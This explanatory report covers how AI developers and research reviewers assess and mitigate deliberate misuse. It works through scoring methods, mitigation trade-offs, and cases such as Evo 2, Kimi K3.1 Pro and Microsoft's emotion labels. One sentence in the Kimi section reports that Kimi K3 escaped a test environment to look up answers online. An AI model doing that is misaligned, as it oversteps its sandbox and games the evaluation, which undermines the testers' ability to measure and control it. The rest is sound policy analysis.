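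The statistical support is weak. Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether the choice of harms depended on the type of bias for eight combinations of field and affected party. The result was significant at the usual 5% level for only one combination, and at a looser 10% level for four more. The students had attended an hour's lecture on bias and harm beforehand, and they could choose only from the listed harms.

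The grid itself may be the most useful part for a misuse check. A team could replace the biases along the top with its misuse scenarios, and would then notice if it had never considered how a scenario affects people who don't use the product.

### How a template directs attention

Any list of prompts makes some harms easier to think of than others. Johnson and Heidari studied this by giving 38 students one of three official impact assessment templates, from Microsoft, the Canadian government or a council of US federal technology officials. The students worked in teams of three or four during one 80-minute class in March 2023. Each team had a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and one or two user representatives, all played by the students.

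Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. Their new concerns followed the wording of their template. Five students who had used Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their main concerns, and nobody else did. Several who had used the American template, the only one with a question about people under 18, began to worry about children.

Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, and every student took part in a team discussion that might have changed opinions without any template. But only students with Microsoft's form raised concerns about stereotyping, which discussion alone would not explain, so the template probably directed their attention. The same could happen with misuse. If a form asks about surveillance but not fraud, its users will tend to write about surveillance.

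After the exercise, more students also suggested ways to reduce a harm instead of just naming it. One wanted a way to check whether a recording was real or generated. The students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Greater concern may not lead developers to build safer products, and the exercise couldn't test this because the students had no product to change.

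Johnson and Heidari chose these templates partly because many prominent ones had been published without any public evaluation of whether they worked. Where evaluations existed, most focused on whether a tool was usable and neglected whether it changed how people develop AI, according to Berman, Goyal and Madaio's analysis of 37 publications, *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024). People may also be less willing to adopt a tool than their ratings of its usefulness suggest. The 30 designers in the card survey, who had only watched videos of the original version, rated it 6.47 out of 7 for usefulness on average, but 5.57 for their likelihood of adopting it. Most were reluctant to leave the software they already worked in.

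## Turning an answer into a design decision

A team that has written a dozen misuse scenarios can rarely prevent all of them, and every measure will have drawbacks for someone. The team has to decide which scenarios justify changing the design, then choose changes it can defend to the people who face those drawbacks, most of whom will never misuse the system.

### Ranking the scenarios

The team can judge likelihood from reports of similar crimes, and severity from how many people would be harmed and how badly. Barrett and colleagues adapted a severity scale from NIST's guidance on risk assessment and added factors that could make a harm catastrophic for society.

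The team should also ask whether anyone could undo the harm. A bank can refund stolen money, but an apology may not repair a friendship that a faked voice message has ruined. A company can also switch off a dangerous feature in software it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), nobody can recall high-risk biological data once it reaches the open web.

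Finally, the team should ask what the system lets a misuser do that they couldn't already do by other means. The answer can overturn a ranking based on the other tests. In the voice-cloning example, stopping the office manager would prevent nearly all the harm he does, but the fraudster could use another service.

### Why multiplied scores mislead

A common shortcut is to score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers, but this can rank misuses in the wrong order. Suppose one misuse happens about 100 times a year and costs the victim $1,000 each time. The team gives it 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, for a score of 10. Another happens about once a century and costs $1 billion, so it gets 1 and 5, for a score of 5. The second misuse scores half as high, but it costs an average of $10 million a year, 100 times the first's $100,000.

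This happens because the scores are only ranks, like places in a race. Between the two misuses in the example, each extra point of severity means a loss 100 times larger. Multiplying the scores also produces many ties. The 25 possible pairs give only 14 different products, and a trivial nuisance that happens every day gets the same 5 as a very unlikely catastrophe.

The scores are also unreliable, since even the experienced raters in the Farsight experiment barely agreed with each other. The likelihood of deliberate misuse changes with the design, because a misuser who is blocked on one route will try another, like Schneier's burglar. Adding factors for reversibility and the means a misuser already has would make the scores larger without fixing either problem.

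It is safer to consider severity and reversibility first. If a scenario could kill people or cause serious, irreversible harm, the team should send it to someone outside the team who can delay the launch, even if the scenario seems unlikely. Barrett and colleagues quote an early NIST paper on the need to emphasize "low probability, high consequence effects", which multiplying likelihood by severity tends to obscure. For the remaining scenarios, the team can estimate harm in ordinary quantities, such as victims per 10,000 users, and subtract the harm that would happen without the product. The estimate can be a wide range if the team records its basis.

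The scenario format limits how many products go to the outside reviewer. An imaginative person can connect almost any product to a disaster, but the team will usually be unable to fill in every item if the disaster is far-fetched.

### Six choices and what they cost

Once the team knows which scenarios matter most, it can respond in six broad ways. The table lists them roughly in the order they become fixed.

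| Choice | When the team settles it | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build the system | Before work starts | All of its benefits |
| Narrow the function | During design | Every good use of the missing feature |
| Leave data out of training | Before training | Accuracy on that subject, including for researchers and defenders |
| Limit access | Before launch | Time and privacy, and the product itself if the check wrongly refuses them |
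| Monitor use | Before launch, for use afterwards | Privacy, and sometimes an account suspended by mistake |
| Restrict release | When deciding what to publish | The freedom to inspect, adapt and run the system themselves |

Access limits and monitoring depend on the last choice, because they work only while the developer controls the computers that run the system. A team that plans to publish its model for download therefore has to rely mainly on the first three. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can use all six and can correct a mistake after launch.

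For the most dangerous misuses, developers combine several of these measures. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers data filtering, further training, monitoring, access control, and pre-launch tests that inform the other four. Further training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, which limits what it does without removing the underlying knowledge.

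Measures taken earlier in development are harder for a misuser to reverse, but also harder for the developer to get right. *Position* (2026), a paper about how censors could use safety techniques, describes changing the original training data as the control that takes the most effort and alters a model's knowledge most fundamentally. Controls applied while the model is running are much easier to alter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls data curation powerful, but warns that experiments with it can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

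Ordinary users can lose little if the dangerous material is easy to separate from the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of a language model's training data. The model then did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and its general abilities hardly suffered. The paper also found that filtering was unusually resistant to attempts to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data.

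Nobody could reliably fill in a column showing how much misuse each choice prevents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Some scenarios also need action by others, such as the bank that relies on voice checks. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, similarly stresses society-wide measures to complement technical safeguards.

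### The voice-cloning company chooses

The fictional company wants to stop strangers from copying other people's voices, and it is considering two limits on access. With a live consent check, the speaker reads a sentence the software has just chosen, and the software compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. With clinician referral, a doctor or speech therapist must confirm that the new user needs the product.

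Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 people who sign up intend fraud and the other 9,980 are legitimate. All the figures here are invented.

| | Live consent check | Clinician referral |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters stopped | 16 | 19 |
| Legitimate users excluded | 300 | 4,000 |
| Exclusions per fraudster stopped | about 19 | about 211 |

The last row makes referral look better than it is, because the consent check would already stop 16 fraudsters. Choosing referral instead stops three more and excludes another 3,700 legitimate users, or about 1,230 for each extra fraudster stopped.

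The answer depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 200 of the 10,000 intended fraud and the measures worked as well as before, referral would stop 30 more fraudsters than the consent check. With the same 3,700 exclusions, the number of patients excluded per extra fraudster stopped would fall to about 123. More generally, referral stops an extra 15% of the fraudsters, so if there are F of them, the number excluded per extra fraudster stopped is 3,700 divided by 0.15F. A company willing to exclude at most 100 patients to stop one more fraudster would choose referral only if F were above about 247.

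The company has to set that limit of 100 by judgment. A family that loses its savings and a patient who can't speak in their own voice suffer different kinds of harm, and the data can't determine how to weigh one against the other. The company should write the limit down so that a reviewer can disagree with it.

The calculation also counts every fraudster turned away as a fraud prevented. If half of them went to another voice-cloning service, the number of extra exclusions caused by referral would double to about 2,470 for each fraudster who gave up.

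Based on these figures, the company should start with the consent check and use the first months of operation to improve its estimate of F. It should also look at who the 300 excluded people are. Many would probably be patients who have already lost their speech and can't read a sentence aloud, so the check would exclude some of the people who need the product most. Suppose a video call with the patient and a therapist let 250 of the 300 back in without admitting any fraudsters. The company would then exclude about three innocent people for each fraudster stopped, instead of about 19. It should also word the refusal politely, since 300 of the 316 people who received it would be innocent.

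Neither measure would stop the abusive former husband. To address that scenario, the developers would have to change the function, for example by letting only the patient export audio files, and estimate the cost of that change separately.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, released with its partners in February 2025. It can predict whether a mutation is likely to cause disease, and it can write long new genetic sequences. The developers published the model, its code and its training data so that other scientists could use them. As a result, the developers could not control access or monitor use.

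Brixi, Durrant and colleagues relied mainly on leaving data out of training. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. When they tested the model, it was poor at predicting the sequences of such viruses, and its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses were unrelated to the mutations' measured effects. When testers tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random.

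The developers gave up a useful ability, because Evo 2 gives little help to a virologist studying how a human virus might mutate, even if the aim is a vaccine. The training data still include viruses that infect bacteria, so the team did not give up virus research altogether. The New York Times (2026) reported in August that Arc scientists had used AI to create new kinds of viruses, which raised hopes for medicine and fears about new pathogens.

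Brixi and colleagues warn that further training on a specific task may get round the exclusion. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* describes this as easy for a malicious user. That seems to conflict with the resistance to fine-tuning reported in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two models were trained on very different data. Much may depend on how easily an attacker can obtain the excluded data. According to Axios, more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would control some biological data much as health records are now. Such controls would make exclusions like Evo 2's harder to reverse.

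The developers made this decision out of their own concern about misuse, and outside advice supported it. The team had excluded the same viruses from the earlier Evo 1. In *AI and biosecurity* (2024), outside researchers calling for governance note that Evo 1's creators had warned about harmful synthetic microorganisms and asked for a discussion with security experts. The Evo 2 team then worked with outside experts on the exclusion and on tests of the model. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) credits a Stanford medical professor's laboratory with helping the team develop and release the model responsibly.

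*Protein Set Transformer* describes a model for studying viruses through their proteins. Its developers considered a similar risk but kept their data because they judged the danger to be low. Only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans, and only four of those are on an official American list of possible bioterrorism agents. The developers reasoned that so few examples would have little influence on what the model learned. This argument is reasonable for the model as released, but it applies less to what somebody could do by training it further. Still, removing all the viruses would have meant not building the model, since its purpose is to study them.

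### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It planned to publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run and modify it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced this to security material in its general data and security exercises among the model's training tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

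Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. On its test of attacks on real software, such as the Linux operating system, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts and the released model solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts doubled the share of failed tasks but removed only about a sixth of the model's improvement over K3.

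One likely reason is that Moonshot built on an existing model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training, so it probably kept most of K3's security knowledge. Evo 2, by contrast, was never trained on the excluded viruses. General coding skill also helps with hacking, and Moonshot could not have removed that skill without ruining the product.

Even K3 could carry out real attacks. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies published their findings in July 2026 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* quotes their conclusion that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, if somebody directed it and gave it initial access. The new model is much better at exploiting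 flaws and, once downloaded, is beyond Moonshot's control.

The cuts also hurt defenders, who look for the same flaws in order to fix them. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review, and the released model will be somewhat worse at this. Neither Maier nor Constantin reports whether the cuts also made the model worse at ordinary coding, which most customers would want to know.

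An internal check and outside pressure probably both contributed to Moonshot's decision to retrain. Moonshot measured a dangerous ability, found where it came from, changed the training and measured again, which is close to how a misuse check should work. But it did so after the official assessment, after K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up answers online, and while the White House was accusing the company of using banned chips. China's government also proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, but AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) dates that proposal to the week before the release, probably too late to have prompted the retraining.

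### Microsoft and emotion inference

Microsoft was already selling a face service that could label a photograph of someone's face with an emotion such as anger, sadness or surprise. In June 2022 it announced that it would withdraw this feature, along with others that guessed attributes such as age and gender. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using the features.

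An employer or a school could have used the emotion labels to judge people who didn't know software was reading their faces. Microsoft's stated reasons included privacy and the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are and whether faces reveal them in the same way across groups and settings. A customer who trusted the labels would therefore often have misused the tool, because it did not do what it appeared to do. Better accuracy would have addressed only part of the concern.

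Customers who had built the feature into their own software had to remove it or find another supplier, which an earlier decision would have spared them. Microsoft made an exception for accessibility so that it could keep using the technology in products such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people. This preserved one of the most valuable uses without offering the feature to every customer.

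An internal check was the immediate cause, since Microsoft presented the withdrawal as part of bringing the face service into line with its Responsible AI Standard. But outside critics had already argued against emotion recognition. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, called on regulators to ban its use in important decisions about people's lives. Microsoft credited experts both inside and outside the company, so the decision shouldn't be attributed to its internal process alone.

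### "Someone else will build it anyway"

Developers often resist changes like these by arguing that a rival will offer the same capability. If that is true, withholding it deprives legitimate users of something useful and protects nobody. The voice-cloning company could make this argument about its fraudster, and Moonshot could make it about hacking. Moonshot reported that a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 85.7% of the tasks in Moonshot's test.

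The argument depends on who else offers the capability, how good it is, what it costs and whether it has safeguards, all of which the team can check. In Moonshot's case, these facts support the cuts, because the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model at exploiting flaws and the released one does not. Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says its model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The closed models are a weaker comparison, though, because their owners can monitor users and revoke their access.

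Even if somebody else will eventually build it, that may take a while. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a British government estimate that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. Defenders can use such a delay to fix software before attackers everywhere have the same tools. *The time window before biological AI spreads* similarly argues that preventing misuse in biology requires rules for the period before a new capability becomes widely available.

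A developer may release a model because it adds only a little to what misusers can already do with the most dangerous model available. If every developer reasons this way, each release raises the baseline for the next, and after ten releases misusers may have gained a great deal. A fixed limit on what a model is allowed to help people do avoids this, but a company that keeps to one may lose customers to companies that don't.

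The prediction that everyone else will include the dangerous data can also be wrong because other developers choose to limit their models. The examples in the *Protein Set Transformer* paper include some of the field's best-known models: Evo; AlphaFold 3, whose web server refuses to make predictions for certain viral proteins; and ESM3-open, whose developers filtered viral sequences from its training data.

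The argument is strongest when the capability is already cheap and common and the proposed restriction would hurt many legitimate users. It gives the voice-cloning company a good reason to reject clinician referral, since a determined fraudster would use another service, while 4,000 patients would have nowhere else to go. It is a poor reason to reject the consent check, which would burden legitimate users far less and would stop at least the fraudsters who wouldn't bother to look for another service. If nobody else has released a capability, such as the drug-discovery company's ability to propose new nerve agents, the developer has no existing rival to point to, and the next company could cite the developer's release to make the same argument.

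## Whether review changes research projects

Evo 2's developers left viruses out of its training data because they themselves were worried about misuse. Most academic researchers consider misuse only when a funder or a conference asks about it. Some projects change afterwards, but nobody has measured how many change because of a concern about misuse.

### Why researchers put the question off

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists who did applied research at North American universities. They asked about all kinds of unintended consequences, including misuse. None of the scientists looked for such consequences on their own initiative. They considered them when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. Ten said they didn't spend enough time thinking about them, and four said they spent none.

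Pressure to publish was one reason. A machine-learning professor described wanting to keep going and get results instead of stopping to think. Others believed the question wasn't theirs to answer. Several relied on their ethics board, but American boards are told to disregard the long-range effects of applying research. Some thought their good intentions made harm unlikely, though misuse depends on other people's intentions. One said that "researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful."

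A doctoral student in language technology said that anyone who wanted to produce fake news at scale "probably wouldn't even have used our model". He may have been right, but many participants said similar things about their own work, and none could say at what stage research would become important enough to need a question about misuse. The same student had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. He accepted this because it was "kind of why they were funding us", which also made the funder unlikely to object.

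Bad experiences seem to have changed more projects than forms did. Eighteen of the 20 researchers had seen unintended consequences from their work, and 13 of them described how this affected later decisions. Three had ended a project or dropped an idea. One student's supervisor had rejected an idea at the start because it could have harmful uses. An idea rejected that early doesn't become a paper, so studies of published work will miss the decision.

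### Review before funding at Stanford

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to make researchers consider such questions before they receive a grant. The review began with grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Applicants attach a statement of about one page to their proposal. HAI selects the proposals it wants to fund based on academic merit, sends those to the review panel, and releases no money until the review is complete.

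The instructions in Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* suggest that applicants cover three points for each risk:

- **Description:** what could happen once the research leaves the laboratory and other people control it.
- **Mitigation principle:** what researchers in the field should do to reduce the risk.
- **Research design:** how this particular project will put the principle into practice.

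In one of the template's examples of dual use, governments or employers could take over a new sensing technology for surveillance. The people being sensed should control it, so the researchers commit to running the software on the user's device and keeping the data there. No conference form asks for such a specific commitment. Bernstein and colleagues added the requirement to plan mitigations because early applicants had named risks and then argued that those risks were unlikely.

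At least two panel members read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. The first panel included computer scientists, philosophers, sociologists and medical researchers. Each member writes comments and rates their concern from 1 to 5. Applicants never see this score. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must reply. The panel and those applicants then exchange written responses or talk, typically over one or two weeks. The panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

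In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a reply from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41.

One of the small project teams planned to build models that analyse remotely sensed data, such as satellite images, for environmental purposes. The team recognised that authoritarian states could use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that the added risk was small because such states could already collect the data they needed. Panel members objected that naming a malicious use does nothing to prevent it, but they passed the proposal without requiring a reply.

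The other team wanted to detect stress in people at work. It mentioned oppressive employers and governments but proposed nothing specific to stop them, so the panel asked for design features that would. The team explained how it would protect its data, but not what should happen once somebody sold the technology. It then promised to explain the importance of its privacy features in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted this. The promise might influence other developers, but an employer could still buy a version without those features.

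### What researchers said after the first year

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 small projects, and researchers from 23 projects replied. Of the respondents, 58% agreed that the review had influenced their project's design. The published breakdown adds up to 26 people, of whom 15 agreed, and five of them chose "somewhat agree", the mildest form of agreement.

The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. The interval is wide because few people answered. It accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the 12 missing projects had less to report or the fact that a few respondents had chosen this grant programme because of the review.

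The larger problem is that the 58% is self-reported. The respondents had recently been through a review that controlled their funding, and "influenced" could mean anything from adopting a new research question to reconsidering a paragraph. Nobody compared the project plans before and after the review, or with those of similar projects that had no review.

The interviews are more informative because the interviewers asked for specifics. Sixteen people from 15 projects took part, and four named a concrete change. One rebuilt the project's main research question around privacy, and another changed the project's approach to privacy and dual use. Six expected the review to shape their work but said it was too early to name a change. Five saw no effect. The last said the panel's comments could have changed how the team collected data, but the team had already collected it, even though the review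 took place before funding.

The panel raised issues that applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 small projects, according to Bernstein and colleagues' analysis of the documents. Applicants had mentioned dual use in ten statements, and panel members raised it as a new concern in eight. But panel members suggested specific mitigations for only six projects, and some researchers wanted more help. One complained that the panel hadn't helped the team judge how serious each problem was or whether the benefits outweighed it.

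### The toxicity predictor

By November 2024 the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals, according to a submission in which Stanford HAI (2024) urged the US National Science Foundation to consider harm to society when it awards grants. Deliberate misuse was raised as a risk in 61% of HAI's projects, second only to bias at 80%. In the first year, applicants and panel members together had raised dual use in at most 18 of the 35 small projects, or 51%. Generative AI may explain some of the increase, as may the template, which now lists dual use among the common risks. The 61% counts projects in which somebody raised the risk, so it doesn't measure how many projects changed.

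One of these projects was software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The drug-discovery scientists had shown that people can also use such software to look for poisons. The Stanford researchers noticed this danger while working through the template's examples, before they built the tool. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it.

The panel thought this plan was too weak for a tool so attractive to malicious users, and encouraged the researchers to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily went back to the panel for help. The panel evidently had no ready answer either. David Magnus, one of the review's founders, recalled in Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) that researchers who asked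 how to prevent misuse "had no idea of what to do". He and others then wrote a framework for biomedical research, published in November 2024. It recommends measures such as restricted access, and procedures for stopping a project whose risks outweigh its benefits.

The template worked well here because it led researchers to identify a serious potential misuse while they could still change any part of the tool. But Stanford HAI doesn't report whether they changed the model, its data or its release. The known result is a set of guidelines for later projects.

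No later study of the programme's results appears to have been published. The programme's own page, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, cites only the first-year figures. The review continues, and applicants for Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, worth up to $75,000 each, had to include the one-page statement. Winners must file a final report on their findings, impact and publications. The call for proposals doesn't mention reporting on whether winners kept their promises about risk, although Bernstein and colleagues had planned to request yearly updates. Adding that question to the final report would take little effort, and the answers would be better evidence than another opinion survey.

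The European Research Council, which funds research across the European Union, has more power to hold researchers to their commitments. In projects with complex ethical issues, the mitigations they promise become part of the grant contract, according to *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025).

### Early studies of conference statements

Research on review at publication began with the impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, studied 300 of them, recording which kinds of impact authors discussed, how specific and certain they were, and what they recommended. *AI Ethics Statements* compared all 1,898 by subject, region and type of institution. According to Do and colleagues' summary of this research, authors rarely said who should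 prevent the harms they described, and those who did often called for action without taking responsibility themselves.

These studies are now mostly of historical interest, because NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year. They also relied on finished papers, which can't show whether writing the statement changed the research. Some of Do and colleagues' participants doubted that it did. One said authors think about consequences when writing and not "when they are designing studies".

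Other early work followed flagged papers within a single review cycle. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted several with conditions. ICLR's organisers screened 190 flagged papers for the 2023 conference. But nobody checked what researchers did after a conference rejected their paper.

### Following flagged papers to their next version

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) checked whether review changes research projects. They chose ICLR because it publishes every submission and its reviews, while NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if their authors agree.

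A dataset of 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 reviews, includes 2,498 papers with an ethics flag. The first flags appear in 2022, when there were 107, and the number reached 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of co-authors before submitting it elsewhere, so Nishi and colleagues searched a database of academic papers for similar titles, surnames and phrases. They narrowed 6,618 candidates to the 601 best matches, read each pair, and kept 446 that were clearly two versions of one project.

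For each pair, they found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and assigned the result to one of five categories. The "procedures" category includes consent, oversight, access and release, while "methods" covers data, models, evaluations and experimental design.

| Change related to the flagged concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that a reader could observe | 217 | 48.7% |
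| Mainly wording, such as claims, limitations or discussion of harms | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

Procedures or methods therefore changed in 76 cases, or 17%. Some authors in this group added safety evaluations, obtained consent or got ethics board approval. Others removed information that identified people, or changed who could have the data. Under this scheme, a new paragraph warning that people could use a model for disinformation would count as a change in wording, while a decision to restrict who can download the model would count as a change in procedure.

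Nishi and colleagues also read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often answered ethical criticisms at length while reviewers could still raise their scores. Some made partial concessions that were missing from the next version. After a rejection, the original reviewers have no more say in the paper, and the next conference's reviewers may never learn of the concern.

In most of these histories, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical problem. In at least one, that reviewer gave the paper a 6 while the others gave it a 4 or 5. An author in that position has good reason to work on the technical complaints first, since those probably did more to get the paper rejected.

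Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview agreed. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip". Another said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". The third had cut the criticised material and recruited 5,000 people to label data again, but said the main criticism was about presentation. These accounts help explain the pattern in the papers, but three interviews are too few to show how common such attitudes are.

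### How much the 17% can tell us

The figure covers all six kinds of concern that ICLR's flags include, not only misuse, and Nishi and colleagues don't report separate results for each. ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), also lists inappropriate applications beside other concerns, including bias, privacy and security, legal compliance and responsible research practice. Nishi and colleagues read 25 histories in full, four of which concerned harmful applications. Papers flagged for misuse could change less often than the rest, because deleting names from a data set is easier than making a dangerous ability safe, but they could also change more often, because authors can restrict a release even when the research is finished.

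The study also has no comparison group of unflagged papers. Authors routinely add experiments between conferences, and a technical reviewer might well have asked for some of the same evaluations. If 10% of similar unflagged papers had gained comparable safeguards, the flags would account for only about 7 of the 17 percentage points. For the papers Nishi and colleagues traced, 17% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often a flag visibly changed the research.

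That ceiling doesn't apply to the papers outside the sample. Nishi and colleagues matched 446 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers, about 24%. The other 1,411 include papers the search missed and projects the authors abandoned, some perhaps because of the flag. Many of the 2026 papers may not have had time to reappear. The study also leaves out 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Most of these were presumably accepted, and their authors had the strongest reason to satisfy the reviewers.

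Review hasn't necessarily failed when the research stays the same. A reviewer can be wrong, and if the complaint was that the authors hadn't discussed a risk, then discussing it is the right response. Nishi and colleagues classified the changes but didn't assess what should have changed. They met regularly to keep their labels consistent but don't report how often they agreed, and it must sometimes have been hard to tell a reworded procedure from a new one.

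Even so, the result counts against the idea that a flag redirects research. In 370 of 446 cases, the authors took the project to another audience without changing the methods or procedures that a reviewer had objected to, which would be reassuring only if a great many of the flags were mistaken.

This 17% is based on changes Nishi and colleagues found in the papers, while Stanford's 58% is based on what researchers believed, so the two figures don't show that early review works three times as well. The closest Stanford equivalent is that four of 16 interviewees could name a concrete change, which is still self-report from a very small group.

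The better argument for early review is that more of the project can still be changed. The Stanford researcher who rebuilt a project around privacy could do so because the work had barely begun, whereas an ICLR author with the same realisation would have had to start again. But once HAI releases the money, the panel can do little to enforce a promise to restrict a tool, just as ICLR's reviewers cannot enforce a concession made in a rejected paper.

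Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. An independent ethics reviewer would judge the concern without telling the other reviewers. This would make it harder for authors to quietly drop a concession, but they would also have to keep answering mistaken flags. Nishi and colleagues also propose that conferences match ethics reviewers more closely to the subject and review a project's ethics early, before authors can submit the full paper.

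### The burden on researchers and reviewers

Each of these proposals means more work, and many academics think there is already too much. One participant in Do and colleagues' study described a widespread view that considering consequences "just adds more burden on the researcher". *Atomist or holist*, an article on ethics in AI research, lists high opportunity costs among the problems with impact statements. Writing a statement takes time away from research, and it may achieve nothing for a theorist with no plausible misuse to report.

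All 26 survey respondents were willing to go through the Stanford review again, about 18 of them voluntarily and about eight only if required. Those whom the panel had asked to reply, and who had therefore done the most work, would all do so voluntarily. Twenty of the 26 also agreed that the panel should be able to reject a proposal. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who helped found the review, said in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that he had expected complaints about "red tape".

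This is good evidence against the claim that researchers can't tolerate review, but it comes from people whose projects HAI wanted to fund and the panel later supported. Researchers who stayed away because of the extra page weren't in the survey, and anyone who hopes for another grant will probably accept a short form. The review was also light. One engineer's team planned to spend two hours thinking of ways its technology could be misused, and nearly all the interviewees said they wouldn't have time for a much heavier process. Another engineer, whom the panel had asked for several replies, said the last reply felt like "busy work" because the questions weren't going to change the design.

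The survey also didn't measure the burden on the panel, which may be the harder problem. Waeiss and colleagues, most of whom worked on the Stanford review, acknowledge that the review takes a lot of academics' time and can delay grants. They worry that a larger version would become a perfunctory checklist. Magnus said that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be very different from reviewing 35 or 40. ICLR's reviewers flagged 1,100 papers in 2026, and early review of every project would involve far more.

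Bernstein and colleagues suggest that staff or junior researchers could screen proposals first, which they think would cut the faculty panel's load by about half. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme used a similar process, in which applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues and explained any they declared, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. In European Research Council competitions, staff generally reviewed the proposals that raised no immediate issue, and outside experts examined those that needed more attention.

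Screening saves the most time when applicants recognise their own risks, which is difficult with misuse. The drug-discovery scientists would probably have declared nothing on a form like this, so a member of staff would have had to spot the danger in a proposal to design medicines.

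## Whether review changes products

A company has more power to prevent misuse than a grant panel or a conference, because it decides what its product does, who can use it and whether it stays on sale. Microsoft used that power when it withdrew emotion labels from a face service that customers were already using. But nobody knows how often a review leads to such a decision. Most researchers have recorded what employees say about their work, and companies choose which outcomes to publish.

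### Checklists have spread

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar concerns, and misuse is a small part of it. The review looks most closely at testing for fairness, making models explainable and writing documentation. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, so they are partly assessing their own field, though much of what they report is unflattering to companies.

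In studies before about 2022, many participants had never used the tools researchers showed them, and some had never heard of them. Since 2023, many participants have said they already use such tools at work. Some said a Google guidebook had shown them risks to customers that they had overlooked. In the past, employees rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work, but by 2024 data scientists and product managers were rewriting checklist items to suit their projects and adding them to their existing software. Some companies have made checklists compulsory and added internal audits.

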